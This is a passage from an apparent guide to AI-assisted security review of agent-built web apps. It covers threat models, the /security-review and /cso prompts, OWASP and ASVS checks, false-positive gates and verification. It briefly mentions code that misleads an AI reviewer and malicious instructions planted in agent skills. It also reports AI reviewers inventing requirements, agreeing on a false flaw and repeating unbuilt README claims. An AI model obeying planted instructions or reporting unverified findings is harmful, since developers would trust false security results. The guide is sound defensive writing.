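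A list of threats doesn't show which components were missed, so a run can look complete without them. According to STRIDE GPT's release notes, before version 0.20 the planner received only the first part of an alphabetical list of files, so one large directory could fill the whole sample. On crAPI, a deliberately vulnerable application from OWASP, the plan left out two of six services, but the tool still reported the run as complete. The tool now samples files from every directory and records whether each planned subsystem was finished, skipped or stopped by an error, but those records don't cover subsystems that never entered the plan. To find such gaps, the owner can compare the component list with the deployment files, the list of routes and the outside services for which the application holds passwords or keys. In the invoice application, a key for the payment provider would show that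 the provider belongs in the diagram.

The hardest failure to notice is a threat model that describes the intended design instead of the code. Say the invoice application's README states that the API verifies all payment messages. The coding agent may have written that sentence while planning the feature and never built the check. An audit agent that starts with the README, as in phase 0 of /cso, can copy the claim into its summary and answer "no" to the spoofing question. The error is hard to spot because the threat model agrees with the documentation. Adamov, Aviv and Mollaeefar and their colleagues all tested tools on diagrams or descriptions, so their results don't show how often this happens with code. The remedy is to require the file and line that enforces each protection the threat model relies on, and to reject the README as evidence.

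## Reviewing the code against the OWASP Top 10

The threat model produces statements to check, such as "every query for an invoice also tests who may see it". In the code review, the agent reads the program to see whether these statements are true and looks for common flaws that the threat model does not cover. Anthropic's /security-review, a ready-made prompt that runs as a command in Claude Code, examines one code change and mentions neither OWASP nor STRIDE. Tan's /cso, another ready-made prompt, examines the whole repository and has one phase for OWASP and another for STRIDE.

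### /security-review

Anthropic publishes the prompt behind the command as *security-review.md*. When a developer types the command, Claude Code first runs four git commands and puts the results into the prompt: the state of the working folder, the names of the changed files, the branch's commits, and the diff, which contains the added and removed lines. The agent then works in three phases:

1. It studies the repository to learn which security libraries the project uses, how it usually checks input, and what its threat model is.
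2. It compares the change with those existing patterns and notes where the new code departs from them.
3. It assesses each changed file, tracing data from user input to sensitive operations such as database queries, and looks for places where a request gains privileges it shouldn't have.

The prompt lists 25 types of flaw in five groups: input validation, authentication and authorisation, cryptography and secrets, code execution, and data exposure. A sub-task, a separate run of the model with its own instructions, searches for these flaws. Further sub-tasks check the findings one by one, and the command drops findings that score too low. The final report gives each finding's file, line number, severity, category and description, a scenario in which an attacker exploits the flaw, and a recommended fix.

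The comparison in phase 2 depends on the quality of the existing code. A new invoice route that doesn't call a function to check ownership stands out if every other invoice route does, but not if none do. AI-written applications can easily lack the check on every route, since coding agents tend to leave out the same protection everywhere, as Ong and Vikati found with login limits.

The command also covers less than its descriptions suggest. Anthropic's *Automated security reviews in Claude Code* tells users that Claude will "analyze your codebase", but the prompt restricts the agent to problems that the change introduces. If the developer has already pushed all of the agent-built invoice application to the main branch, the diff is empty and there is nothing to review. Git also leaves a new file out of the diff until someone runs `git add` on it, so if an agent has just written the payment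 route in a new file, the review could miss that route. The same help page lists vulnerable dependencies among the command's checks, but the prompt tells the agent not to report outdated packages.

A second version, a GitHub Action, runs whenever someone opens a pull request and posts its findings as comments on the relevant lines. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code Security Reviewer*, it analyses only the changed files. It doesn't run on every commit unless the owner turns on an option, so lines added after the first review may go unchecked. The documentation lists Claude Opus 4.1, from August 2025, as the default model, so most users would be better off with a newer one.

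Anthropic's *Automate security reviews with Claude Code* describes two flaws that the Action caught in the company's own code. One was in a local web server and could have let an attacker run code on the machine. The other was in a proxy for managing internal credentials and could have let an attacker make the proxy send requests of their choosing. These examples show that the Action can find serious flaws that depend on context, but the vendor chose them, and they can't be used to estimate how many flaws the Action missed.

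### /cso and its scope flags

Without a flag, the agent runs all 15 phases of /cso. A scope flag restricts the run to some of them, as listed in *cso*:

| Phase | What the agent does | Which limited runs include it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Identifies the languages and frameworks and summarises the architecture | All |
| 1 | Counts the points an attacker can reach | All |
| 2 | Searches the project's history for leaked passwords and keys | `--infra` |
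| 3 | Checks outside packages | `--infra`, `--supply-chain` |
| 4 | Checks the workflows that build and deploy the program | `--infra` |
| 5 | Checks container and cloud configuration files | `--infra` |
| 6 | Looks for webhooks without signature checks and for disabled encryption checks | `--infra` |
| 7 | Checks features that use a language model | `--code` |
| 8 | Looks for malicious instructions in installed agent skills | `--skills` |
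| 9 | Checks the OWASP Top 10 | `--code`, `--owasp` |
| 10 | Asks the STRIDE questions | `--code` |
| 11 | Classifies the application's data by sensitivity | `--code` |
| 12 | Filters and verifies the findings | All |
| 13 | Writes the report | All |
| 14 | Saves the findings to a file | All |

The prompt's list of flags omits phase 1 from three of the limited runs, but a later rule requires it in all of them. If a user combines two scope flags, the agent must stop with an error. The `--diff` flag works with any scope flag and restricts each phase to files changed on the current branch. The `--scope auth` flag limits the review to a single subject, with no fixed list of phases.

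The flag names don't make clear which phases they skip. `--owasp` skips the dependency phase as well as the STRIDE phase, although the Top 10 has a category for dependencies. `--code` skips phase 6, even though a webhook route is code. A `--code` run on the invoice application would therefore skip the search designed to find the forged payment, and could find it only through a more general question in phase 9 or 10.

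Even when phase 6 runs, the search is crude. The agent lists the files that contain webhook routes and checks each for signature verification by searching for words such as "signature", "hmac" or "verify". If the payment file has a function called `verify_amount`, an agent that relies on the word alone will pass the file even if it has no signature verification.

The report has a table of findings and a detailed entry for each, with a step-by-step attack. It ends with a disclaimer that the scan catches common patterns and does not replace a professional audit. The agent also saves a JSON file that records the scope and the phases it ran. If the report lists no dependency findings, a reader should check those two fields to see whether the agent looked for any.

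### The checks in phase 9

Tan's *cso skill (gstack) (part 2)*, copied in September 2026, still uses the 2021 edition of the Top 10. The table below places its checks under the current categories.

| 2025 category | Number in /cso | What the agent looks for |
|---|---|---|
| A01 Broken Access Control | A01 and A10 | Routes without a login check, record numbers taken from the request, access to other users' records or higher roles, and addresses that a user can make the server contact |
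| A02 Security Misconfiguration | A05 | Permission for any website to call the application, missing browser protections, and debugging or detailed errors in production |
| A03 Software Supply Chain Failures | A06 | Nothing of its own. The text refers to phase 3 |
| A04 Cryptographic Failures | A02 | Weak algorithms such as MD5 and DES, keys written into the code, and unencrypted data |
| A05 Injection | A03 | Database commands built by joining text, calls that run system commands, and templates that insert raw text |
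| A06 Insecure Design | A04 | Login limits, account lockout, and business rules that the server enforces |
| A07 Authentication Failures | A07 | How sessions begin and end, password rules, a second login factor, and the expiry of tokens |
| A08 Software or Data Integrity Failures | A08 | Unchecked data from outside. For the build process, the text refers to phase 4 |
| A09 Security Logging & Alerting Failures | A09 | Records of logins, refused requests and administrators' actions, and protection of those records |
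| A10 Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions | None | Nothing |

The old A10 was server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes the server contact an address the attacker chooses, perhaps inside the company's network. According to NVISO's *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026), OWASP merged it into broken access control. The new A10 has no counterpart in phase 9, so a user who wants it covered must add a question, for example "What happens if the login check, the database or the payment provider returns an error?" /cso uses "A03" for injection flaws, but someone using the current list will take it to mean a supply chain problem. Adding the year, as in "A03:2021", avoids the confusion.

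In an `--owasp` run, the reference to phase 3 has no effect because the agent is instructed to skip that phase. The report can then look like a review of all ten categories even though the agent never checked the packages. The report may also omit some results from phase 9, where the agent checks for login limits and audit records, because the filter in phase 12 discards findings that these are missing.

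Several categories start from text searches, which can fail without any sign. Tan credits a user with noticing that version 1 kept only the first 20 lines of some results. In a project with 60 matching routes, the agent would have seen only a third of them and had no reason to suspect there were more. Version 2 forbids cutting off results this way and requires Claude Code's own search tool.

### Choosing the scope, the tools and the number of passes

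A change review on every pull request can still miss a flaw that a change exposes in old code. Suppose the invoice application began with one freelancer as its only user. A route that returns any invoice by its number was harmless then, because every invoice belonged to that person. A later change lets clients create accounts, so they can now use the route to read each other's invoices. The review can miss this because the old route isn't in the diff and an agent running /security-review has instructions not to comment on existing problems.

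An application that agents have built from scratch therefore needs at least one repository review before release, and another whenever a change affects who can log in or what they can see. Running /cso without a flag is one way to do this review. Another is Claude Code Security, a repository scanner that Anthropic released as a limited research preview, according to its *Making frontier cybersecurity capabilities available to defenders* (2026).

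The two prompts also differ in what the agent may do. /security-review lists five git commands that inspect the repository, and tools for listing, searching and reading files and starting sub-tasks. /cso lists general command-line access, writing files, web search and starting other agents. It tells the agent never to modify code, but the agent needs write access to save its report, so the code's safety depends on the agent following that instruction. Running the audit on a disposable copy, on a machine without production passwords, removes most of this risk.

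Web access helps to check packages because new vulnerabilities become public after a model's training has ended. The September 2026 version of /cso looks up these vulnerabilities through a browsing agent called Aside if the user has it. According to Tan's *cso skill (gstack)*, Aside searches with the user's real browser, including signed-in accounts. The prompt limits the queries to package names and versions and asks for read-only requests, but a cautious user may prefer the ordinary search tool, which /cso uses when Aside isn't available.

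Anthropic's GitHub Action needs permission to read the repository and comment on pull requests. The code under review can contain text that misleads the reviewer. Anthropic warns that the action is not hardened against this and should review only trusted changes.

A user must also decide whether one agent should check every category in a single pass. /security-review uses one sub-task for the whole search. Tan's acknowledgements mention a rival collection with separate commands for auditing code, finding secrets and checking packages. Tan writes that /cso gives up this modularity so that the agent can connect what it learns in different phases. For example, predictable file names are a minor problem if a PDF store is private but a serious one if it is public, so an agent needs to see both the names and the storage settings to judge the severity.

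Separate passes let the agent reread the code with one question in mind each time. They also use more tokens, because ten passes may read the same files ten times, and they produce duplicate findings. A payment route without a signature check could turn up under authentication failures in one pass and data integrity in another. Tan gives no measurements to support either choice. For access control, dividing the work by route is probably better than dividing it by category, because the agent must answer for each route and a missing answer is easy to notice.

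### One endpoint, from the request to the finding

Here is the route that returns an invoice, written in Python with FastAPI:

```python
@app.get("/invoices/{number}")
def get_invoice(number: int, user: User = Depends(current_user)):
    return db.query(Invoice).filter(Invoice.number == number).first()
```

The function is short and tidy, and it works when a freelancer opens one of their own invoices. An agent that follows phase 9 literally may overlook it. The prompt's suggested search terms for record numbers taken from the request are `params[:id]`, `req.params.id` and `request.args.get`, which come from other frameworks. None appears here, because FastAPI passes the number in as an ordinary argument. The agent has to go on to the question after the search terms, which is whether user A can reach user B's records by changing an ID.

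To answer it, the agent must complete this trace:

1. The number comes from the web address, so the user controls it.
2. `Depends(current_user)` makes FastAPI call the function `current_user` first. The agent opens that function and sees that it rejects visitors who haven't logged in. It does nothing about invoices.
3. The query selects an invoice by its number alone. The body of the function never uses `user`.
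4. Code elsewhere might still enforce ownership. The agent opens the file that creates `app`, in case a check runs on every request. It opens the file that creates `db`, in case a filter adds the user to every query. It also reads the database's setup files, in case the database itself hides other users' rows. It finds no such protection.
5. The agent establishes who may read an invoice. The threat model names the freelancer who issued it and the client who received it. The route that serves the PDF compares the user with both, which confirms the rule.
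6. The function returns the whole record, including names, amounts and bank details. Invoice numbers run in sequence, so an attacker doesn't have to guess them.

The first three steps give only a suspicion. If the agent stops there and `db` does filter by user, the finding is a false positive. If it skips step 5, it is guessing the rule, and in some applications it would guess wrong. Most of the evidence is outside these three lines, so a review that reads only the diff can't complete the trace.

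An agent that looks only for injection would correctly find none and pass the function. FastAPI rejects anything that isn't a whole number, and the database library keeps the number separate from the command. OWASP's own example of broken access control, reproduced in *Broken Access Control*, likewise puts an account number from the request safely into a prepared query, but never verifies that the account belongs to the person asking.

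The agent should then write a finding like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Title | Any logged-in user can read any invoice |
| Location | `api/invoices.py`, line 18, `get_invoice` |
| Severity | High |
| Category | A01:2025 Broken Access Control, CWE-639 |
| Description | The route checks that the user has logged in, then returns the invoice with the requested number. It doesn't check that the user issued or received that invoice |
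| Attack | A user creates an account, opens `/invoices/1041`, and changes the number to 1042. A simple script can copy every invoice this way |
| Evidence | `current_user` checks only the login. No check in the application setup, the database session or the database's own rules restricts invoices by user. The PDF route does compare the user with the issuer and the client |
| Fix | Add the same comparison to this query, and give the same "not found" reply for a forbidden invoice as for a missing one |
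| Test | Log in as a client and request an invoice between two other people. The reply should be "not found" |

CWE-639 covers systems that let one user reach another's data by changing the value that identifies it. In the database behind GCVE's *Authorization Bypass Through User-Controlled Key*, 5,490 vulnerabilities refer to it. The finding should cite CWE-639 rather than an OWASP category's number. The CWE catalogue has entries for the OWASP categories, but MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A10:2025* explicitly prohibits using that entry's number for a real vulnerability.

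Neither prompt requires the "Evidence" row, but it may be the most useful part. It lists the places where the agent looked for a protection, so a colleague who knows of another place can correct the finding in a minute. A poor finding would contain only the statement "the invoice route lacks proper authorisation", which is true here but which the agent could have written without opening `current_user`.

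### How far the code can settle each category

The invoice flaw required knowledge of a rule as well as of the code. Other categories need more or less outside information, roughly in this order:

| Category | What the code can settle | What else the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| A05 Injection | Whether input reaches a command without protection | Usually little |
| A10 Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions | What the program does when a check fails or crashes | The correct behaviour, where it isn't obvious |
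| A04 Cryptographic Failures | Which algorithms the program uses, and whether keys are in the code | Whether a proxy encrypts the traffic, and where the real keys are |
| A08 Software or Data Integrity Failures | Whether the program checks signatures and handles outside data safely | Who can change the build process |
| A07 Authentication Failures | How the program handles passwords, sessions and tokens | The settings of any outside login service or gateway |
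| A03 Software Supply Chain Failures | Which packages and versions the project uses | A current list of known vulnerabilities |
| A01 Broken Access Control | Which checks exist and which routes lack them | Who is supposed to see and do what |
| A06 Insecure Design | Whether a particular protection exists | The threat model and the business rules |
| A02 Security Misconfiguration | The settings that are in the repository | The settings of the running system |
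| A09 Security Logging & Alerting Failures | Whether the program records an event | Whether anyone receives the alarm and acts on it |

Injection comes first because the whole path from input to command is usually in the code, and the rule against it is the same in every application. An agent can still fail to trace the path in a large program, but it doesn't need to ask the owner what the program is for.

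Access control has no such universal rule. OWASP's *Authorization Cheat Sheet* points out that even a visitor who hasn't logged in may be entitled to see some resources. Auth0, which sells login and authorisation services, argues that static analysers don't have the context to know whether a particular resource should be off limits to the current user. A language model has an advantage here because it can infer a rule from neighbouring routes, names and documentation. The inferred rule may be wrong, so the agent should check it against the facts the owner wrote down before the run.

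Checking for misconfiguration has the same limit as checking the storage settings in the threat model. An agent that reads `DEBUG = False` can't tell whether a setting on the server overrides it.

Logging is even harder to check. OWASP says in *How to use the OWASP Top 10 as a standard* that the only way to test whether logging and monitoring work is to interview people and look at a sample of past incident responses. A tool can detect that a program logs nothing, but may not be able to tell whether it logs the events that matter. An audit should report such categories as partly checked. If it reports "no findings" for both injection and logging, the reader will give the two results equal weight, although the injection result might come from a complete trace and the logging result from a search for the word "log".

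### The Top 10 or the Verification Standard

OWASP calls the Top 10 primarily an awareness document and the "bare minimum" for code review. For code review, it recommends its Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS), a much longer list of requirements that a reviewer can verify. OWASP also discourages tool vendors from claiming full coverage of the Top 10, because tools cannot comprehensively test for risks such as insecure design. It wrote this guidance for the 2021 edition, but insecure design is still on the list. An auditor who reports that an application has "passed the OWASP Top 10" therefore contradicts OWASP's own guidance.

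Version 5.0.0 of the standard came out on 30 May 2025. Requirements are numbered by chapter, section and position, and OWASP advises including the version because the numbers can change. For example, requirement v5.0.0-1.2.5 covers protection against injected operating system commands. Phase 9 of /cso gives the agent a few function names to search for, whereas each requirement in the standard describes a property that the application must have. Requirement 8.4.1, which is relevant to the invoice application, requires controls that prevent one customer's operations from affecting other customers without permission, according to the copy that Glama hosts.

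Precise requirements can catch flaws that a broad category misses. *What's New in ASVS v5* (Yardeni, 2026) describes a login service that sends users a six-digit code and allows five guesses. A reviewer asked whether the service limits guesses would say yes. But when 50 guesses arrived at once, 47 got through, because requests read the counter before others had updated it. A first repair made the shared counter safe for simultaneous access and silenced the automatic tool that looks for such errors, but the service still checked the count and increased it in two separate steps. ASVS requirement 15.4.2 exposes the remaining flaw because it requires a check and the action that depends on it to be a single step.

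The standard can also contradict an audit prompt. Both /security-review and /cso tell the agent to treat UUIDs, a common kind of long identifier, as unguessable. The standard requires at least 128 bits of randomness for values that must be unguessable, and notes that UUIDs have less. The shortfall is usually too small to matter in practice, but a team that has promised to follow the standard will need to change the prompt.

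The main drawback of the ASVS is its length. OWASP's *ASVS requirements* counts 286 requirements in the previous version, 4.0.3. Checking each of them on every route would be slow, and many won't apply. The invoice application doesn't need the chapter on video calls, for example. Yardeni describes the standard as adaptable, so an audit prompt can use the Top 10 for a broad first pass and then add the ASVS requirements that match the threat model. For the invoice application, those would come from the chapters on authorisation, login tokens and file handling.

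The agent should answer each chosen requirement with "met", "not met", "not applicable" or "cannot tell from the code", and give a file and line for the first two. The fourth answer matters because a longer checklist doesn't supply facts missing from the code, such as which customers may share an invoice.

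## Filtering, verifying and fixing what the agent reports

The code review produces a list of candidate findings, many of which may be wrong. For each false positive, someone has to spend time working out why the attack would fail. Agarwal (2026) reports in *Refute-or-Promote* that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, permanently stopped offering rewards for vulnerability reports after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. Audit prompts therefore require the agent to filter its candidates before reporting them, but the filters discard real flaws along with false ones.

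### How many findings are real

*Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025) reports an early test by Semgrep, which sells a static analyser. Semgrep ran Claude Code with Sonnet 4 and Codex with o4-mini on 11 open-source Python web applications. A script asked each agent to look for one type of vulnerability at a time, and Semgrep's researchers checked all 445 findings by hand. They confirmed 46 of Claude Code's 330 findings as real (14% precision) and 21 of Codex's 115 (18%).

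| Type of vulnerability | Claude Code, real findings | Codex, real findings |
|---|---|---|
| Reading another user's records by changing an ID | 13 of 59 (22%) | 0 of 5 |
| Cross-site scripting | 12 of 74 (16%) | 0 of 28 |
| Path traversal | 5 of 36 (14%) | 8 of 17 (47%) |
| Server-side request forgery | 8 of 65 (12%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| Authentication bypass | 6 of 58 (10%) | 5 of 37 (14%) |
| SQL injection | 2 of 38 (5%) | 0 of 5 |

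Semgrep concluded that the agents understood context but lost track of data as it passed through several files and functions, which they must follow to find injection flaws. The evidence that they understood context is weak, because ten of Claude Code's 13 correct reports of improper access to other users' records came from a single application, where all its reports were correct. On the other ten applications, 3 of its 49 reports were correct (6%).

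The prompt probably made the results worse. It told the agent that someone had already reported "several" vulnerabilities of the type in question, whether or not any existed, and asked it to find them all. The models are also well over a year old, so these percentages are a poor guide to what an agent would achieve now.

Semgrep also found that the same prompt gave different answers on the same code. In one application, three identical runs produced 3, 6 and 11 findings, which only partly overlapped. Semgrep suspects that the agent loses details such as function names when it summarises its earlier work to make room for more.

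A 2026 comparison shows how much a tool's precision depends on which findings count as real. For *Please perform a comprehensive security audit*, FeDEX of AISafe Labs ran several tools, including one the company sells, on Gokapi, an open-source file-sharing application with about 35,000 lines of code. The tools also included Claude Code, running Opus 4.6.

| Tool | Findings | False positive | Accepted risk | Weakness without direct impact | Direct impact |
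|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, one-sentence prompt | 24 | 4 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| Claude Code with added security skills | 21 | 14 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| /security-review | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Codex, one-sentence prompt | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Codex Security | 44 | 11 | 8 | 18 | 6 |
| AISafe | 20 | 0 | 7 | 4 | 9 |

Only 4 of Claude Code's 24 findings were plainly false. Eleven described behavior that Gokapi allows by design, such as an optional login method that trusts a header set by another server. Precision was 38% (9 of 24) if the eight weaknesses count as correct findings and 4% (1 of 24) if they don't. A team that compares two tools therefore needs to use the same definition of a correct finding for both.

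The figures favour AISafe's own product, and AISafe sorted the findings itself, although Gokapi's maintainer helped classify them. The product's findings did lead to seven CVE numbers, the public identifiers for individual vulnerabilities. The table also has small errors. The Codex Security row adds up to 43, but the article's text gives 45 findings for that tool and 3 for plain Codex.

### Confidence gates and exclusion lists

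Both /security-review and /cso filter out findings that score below a confidence threshold. In /security-review, a separate sub-task scores each finding from 1 to 10, and the agent drops anything below 8. The prompt's scale describes 7 as "high confidence, likely true vulnerability", so the agent can leave out a flaw it judges to be probably real, as the developer nikiforovall (2026) points out. The default threshold in /cso is also 8. The `--comprehensive` flag lowers it to 2, and findings below 8 are then marked as tentative in the report.

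The score is the model's own estimate, and neither prompt ties it to past results, so a score of 8 doesn't mean that 80% of such findings are real. A team can check how reliable the scores are by recording which findings turn out to be real.

An exclusion list removes whole kinds of finding, however confident the agent is. /security-review has 18 exclusions and /cso has 22, many of them shared. By nikiforovall's count, just over half of the /security-review prompt deals with what not to report. He defends this proportion because the model already knows what SQL injection looks like, and he reads each exclusion as a response to a useless finding from an earlier run. The main shared exclusions remove the following:

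| Excluded by both prompts | Example | What the audit loses | Exception in /cso |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service, exhausted resources and missing rate limits | Unlimited login attempts | The D in STRIDE, and part of A06 and A07 | Unlimited spending on calls to a language model |
| Missing audit logs | No record of who changed a payout account | Most of the R in STRIDE and of A09 | None |
| Forged log entries | A username that adds a false line to the log | More of A09 | None |
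| Missing hardening | No security headers | Much of A02 | Build steps from outside whose version isn't fixed, and build workflows with no named owner |
| Outdated packages | A library with a published vulnerability | Much of A03 | The dependency phase reports them, apart from minor ones |
| Race conditions without a specific attack | Two requests that read a counter at once | Part of A06 | None |
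| Anything in documentation files | A password in a README | Part of A04 | Skill files, because agents follow them as instructions |

The exclusions cover several of the mistakes that coding agents make most often. The first excludes reports of missing rate limits, which Ong and Vikati found in every session, and the hardening exclusion does the same for missing security headers. Both prompts also state that writing unchecked input to a log is not a vulnerability, although log injection was the flaw that models avoided least often in Veracode's tests. Each rule is defensible, since a gateway may limit logins and a forged log entry rarely gives an attacker access to anything. But code may still have these problems even if a default run reports none of them.

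The filter would remove one of the three threats confirmed in the invoice application's threat model, which is that changes to the payout account leave no record. A freelancer could then redirect a payment and deny it, and the owner would have no way to check, even though the audit had covered this threat.

Some of the rules also conflict. One rule in *cso* treats a search pattern that a user can make extremely slow as a real problem. Another discards all denial of service findings except runaway spending on language models, and a slow search pattern is a form of denial of service. The agent has to choose between the rules and may choose differently on the next run.

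Anthropic advises users to adjust the filtering rules to their own code and security needs. For the invoice application, this could mean deleting the exclusion for audit logs and keeping the one for documentation. AWS says its security agent reads such rules from a file called `filtering.md` in the repository. A coding agent with write access to the repository can edit that file, so a person should approve every change to it.

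Developers on Pigweed, a Google project for embedded software, explain false positives in the code. If an agent wrongly reports a possible division by zero, the developer adds an assertion that the divisor is never zero and a comment that refers to the bug report. The next agent can then see why the attack is impossible. An assertion is also safer than an exclusion because, if assertions are enabled, the program stops when the developer was wrong.

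### What a strict gate costs

Suppose an agent has 120 candidate findings, of which 20 are real and 100 are false. Its gate keeps 60% of the real ones and 5% of the false ones, so the report contains 12 real findings and 5 false ones, and the gate discards the other 8 real ones. Precision rises from 17% (20 of 120) to 71% (12 of 17).

The gate drops 103 candidates, which saves almost 26 hours if each takes 15 minutes to check. That is a little over three hours for each of the eight bugs lost. The owner of a small public website with no accounts might accept this, but the owner of the invoice application probably shouldn't, because one of those bugs could allow the forged payment.

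As agents improve, the gate removes fewer false positives for each real bug it loses. If a better agent reports the same 20 real bugs but only 10 false positives, the same gate removes nine or ten of the false positives and still loses eight real bugs. A threshold that suited the models of 2025 may be too strict for those of late 2026.

/cso also applies the same threshold twice, first to the first agent's score and then to a verifier's. If each step independently kept 60% of the real findings, only about 7 of the 20 would survive. The actual loss is probably smaller because the two scores will often agree, but no published measurement shows by how much. The file that /cso saves records how many candidates each filter removed, but not what they were. A user can ask for one line about each removed candidate, which is quick to read and lets them restore a real finding.

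The /cso prompt includes the line "Zero noise is more important than zero misses." A security team can reasonably prefer the opposite. In *Hunting Vulnerabilities Using Frontier Models* (2026), Okta's researchers chose a method they knew would produce many false positives, because even these could give them ideas for further research. They also recorded every step the agents took so that an expert could go back to anything interesting. This approach suits specialists who have time to investigate. A short report is more useful to a developer who wants an answer before merging a change, and the wider search can wait for a scheduled run in comprehensive mode.

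### Verifying by argument

A verifier is a second agent or a test that checks a finding before the user sees it. In /cso, each verifier is an agent that receives the file, the line number and the filtering rules, but not the first agent's explanation, so a persuasive explanation can't influence it. The verifier must therefore find the problem again from scratch, which for the invoice route would mean repeating the whole trace. If it stopped when it saw that the route requires a login, it would give a low score and the audit would lose a real finding.

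The word "VERIFIED" in a /cso report can mislead, because the agent may use it after tracing the code without carrying out an attack. For a webhook, the agent traces the request through the code to see whether anything checks the signature, and the prompt forbids it to send a request. If the agent can't start other agents, it rereads the code itself and has to say so.

Asking a model to explain its verdict can make it reject more correct code. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct and a buggy solution, and asked whether the code met the requirement. On one set of tasks, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 26% of the correct solutions when it gave only a verdict, 59% when it also had to explain the verdict, and 73% when it had to propose a fix as well. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 26% to 34% and then 36%.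 In almost half of all wrongful rejections, the model claimed a logic error, often without giving an example that would show it. In another 14%, it invented a requirement.

Jin and Chen then used each proposed fix to test the model's rejection of the code. They ran the original program and the fixed one through the same tests. They overturned the rejection if both passed and behaved alike, because the fix was unnecessary, or if only the original passed, because the model had broken working code. If only the fixed version passed, the bug was real. On the same set of tasks, this reduced wrongful rejections from 55% to 16% on average. For most models, it also let slightly more buggy programs through.

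These were short exercises that already had tests, the models are no longer current, and the bugs weren't security flaws. The result still matters for audit prompts because both /security-review and /cso require an explanation, an attack scenario and a recommended fix for every finding. It may be safer to have one agent decide whether the flaw exists before asking for a fix.

Adding more reviewers doesn't solve the problem if they all make the same mistake. More than 80 agents took part in Agarwal's first campaign against OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. They endorsed a report of a serious flaw in how the library decrypts messages, and all ten agents assigned to review it confirmed it. The supposed flaw was a Bleichenbacher oracle, which lets an attacker send many altered messages and learn from differences in the replies which ones had valid padding, the filler added before encryption.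 With enough replies, the attacker can decrypt the original message.

The agents assumed that valid padding meant the library had recovered the real key. This is true of the original message. But when an altered message happens to have valid padding, the library recovers a wrong key, and the next integrity check fails just as it does for invalid padding, so the attacker learns nothing. Another agent, which had not seen the earlier discussion, compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The two cases with a wrong key returned identical values, which disproved the finding.

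The reviewers' agreement was weaker evidence than it looked because they weren't independent. If ten reviewers each had an independent 20% chance of making this mistake, the chance of all ten making it would be about one in ten million. Agarwal attributes such errors to shared training data and cites Kim and colleagues, who found that when two language models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

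Agents can also be wrong when they all reject a finding. Agarwal's agents all dismissed a flaw in lcms2, a colour management library, because an attack seemed to need a 174-megabyte file. Another agent, assigned to search for other dimensions that would trigger the flaw, found a 4.8-kilobyte file that worked. The flaw later received a CVE number.

After the OpenSSL mistake, Agarwal made testing mandatory. In the final procedure, some agents argue for a candidate flaw while others try to refute it. Candidates that survive are tested, then passed to a model from another company. Across seven targets, this procedure eliminated about 79% of roughly 171 candidates. Most were eliminated in the first two stages, which rely on argument, so argument is useful for discarding weak claims with little effort. Agarwal worked alone, changed the procedure along the way and did not measure how many real flaws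 the procedure discarded.

### Verifying by test

A test is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on whether a reviewer finds the explanation convincing. For example, an agent used by GitHub's security researchers reported that one version of the login service in Rocket.Chat, a messaging application, accepted any password. The code started the password comparison but didn't wait for the result, and JavaScript treats an unfinished comparison as true. The researchers found this hard to believe, so they set up a test server and logged in with a wrong password.

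To test the invoice flaw, a developer creates accounts for a freelancer, the freelancer's client and a stranger on a copy of the application. The stranger logs in and requests the invoice. If the server returns the invoice, the flaw is real. If the server replies "not found", the developer should check that the invoice exists and that the freelancer can open it, because missing test data would produce the same reply.

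A test can also wrongly confirm a finding. In Agarwal's work on wolfSSL, another encryption library, a test meant to detect a leak of secret information detected its own calculation instead. Running the same test on a version that should be safe can expose this kind of error, because the test is wrong if it detects an attack there too. Some findings can only be tested on a system that a developer can't easily copy, such as the payment provider's live service, and the report should mark these as untested.

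### Staged pipelines

GitHub's open-source workflow splits the search into stages. The model first divides the repository into components and records where outside input enters and what an ordinary user may do. It then suggests kinds of vulnerability that each component might have, without checking whether they exist. Next, starting with a fresh context, the model audits each suggestion and must supply a realistic attack with files and line numbers. The instructions say that the suggestions are speculation and that finding no problem is acceptable, whereas Semgrep's prompt did the opposite.

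In more than 40 repositories, the model suggested 1,003 issues and marked 139 as vulnerabilities. Removing duplicates left 91, which the researchers checked by hand. They rejected 20 as false and 52 as too minor to report, and kept 19 as serious. Precision was 78% counting minor flaws and 21% counting only serious ones. The false positives had sound evidence from the code, but something else, such as a browser protection or another layer of login checks, often prevented the attack.

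GitHub used newer models and different applications from Semgrep, so we can't attribute all of the higher precision to the staged workflow. The researchers also don't report checking the 864 suggestions that the model rejected, some of which may have been real. When they added another stage to filter out minor findings, it removed about half of them but also downgraded a few borderline vulnerabilities that the researchers had thought worth reporting. They preferred to keep the wider list.

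Anthropic's Claude Security, a plugin for Claude Code, devotes more of its process to verification. According to nikiforovall, one agent maps the code, others search it for flaws, and three verifiers examine each candidate without seeing one another's votes. One checks whether an attacker can reach the flaw, another checks what harm it would do, and the third checks whether something already prevents it. Each must vote "false positive" unless it can confirm a complete attack path, with a file and line for every part. An ordinary program then counts the votes and keeps findings that at least two verifiers support. If a verifier fails to return a vote, the program drops the finding and logs it.

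At the highest effort setting, a finding with only two votes goes to three new verifiers, and another agent then looks for the best reason to reject each finding that survives. The verifiers answer different questions, so they should be less likely to repeat each other's mistakes. But they still only read the code, so they could all accept the same false assumption, as happened with OpenSSL. nikiforovall acknowledges that the design also drops some real findings to make the report shorter.

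OpenAI's counterpart, Codex Security, officially scans only commits from the previous two months, so FeDEX had to rearrange Gokapi's history to make it examine the whole repository. The first run reported one minor finding. The second reported 45, including two ways to plant a script in another user's browser that none of the earlier tools had found. But the second run also missed a permission flaw that plain Codex had reported, and it listed some vulnerabilities several times from different angles. The product was an early version, and OpenAI did not officially support using it this way.

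### Proving a fix with a test

Anthropic suggests asking Claude Code to write the fix after a finding has been verified. The order matters because fixing a false positive can do damage. In Semgrep's test, the agent sometimes "fixed" safe JavaScript by escaping text that the program had already escaped, which broke the code. In one application, the agent's fix for a real flaw was incomplete because it didn't use the project's existing class for checking permissions.

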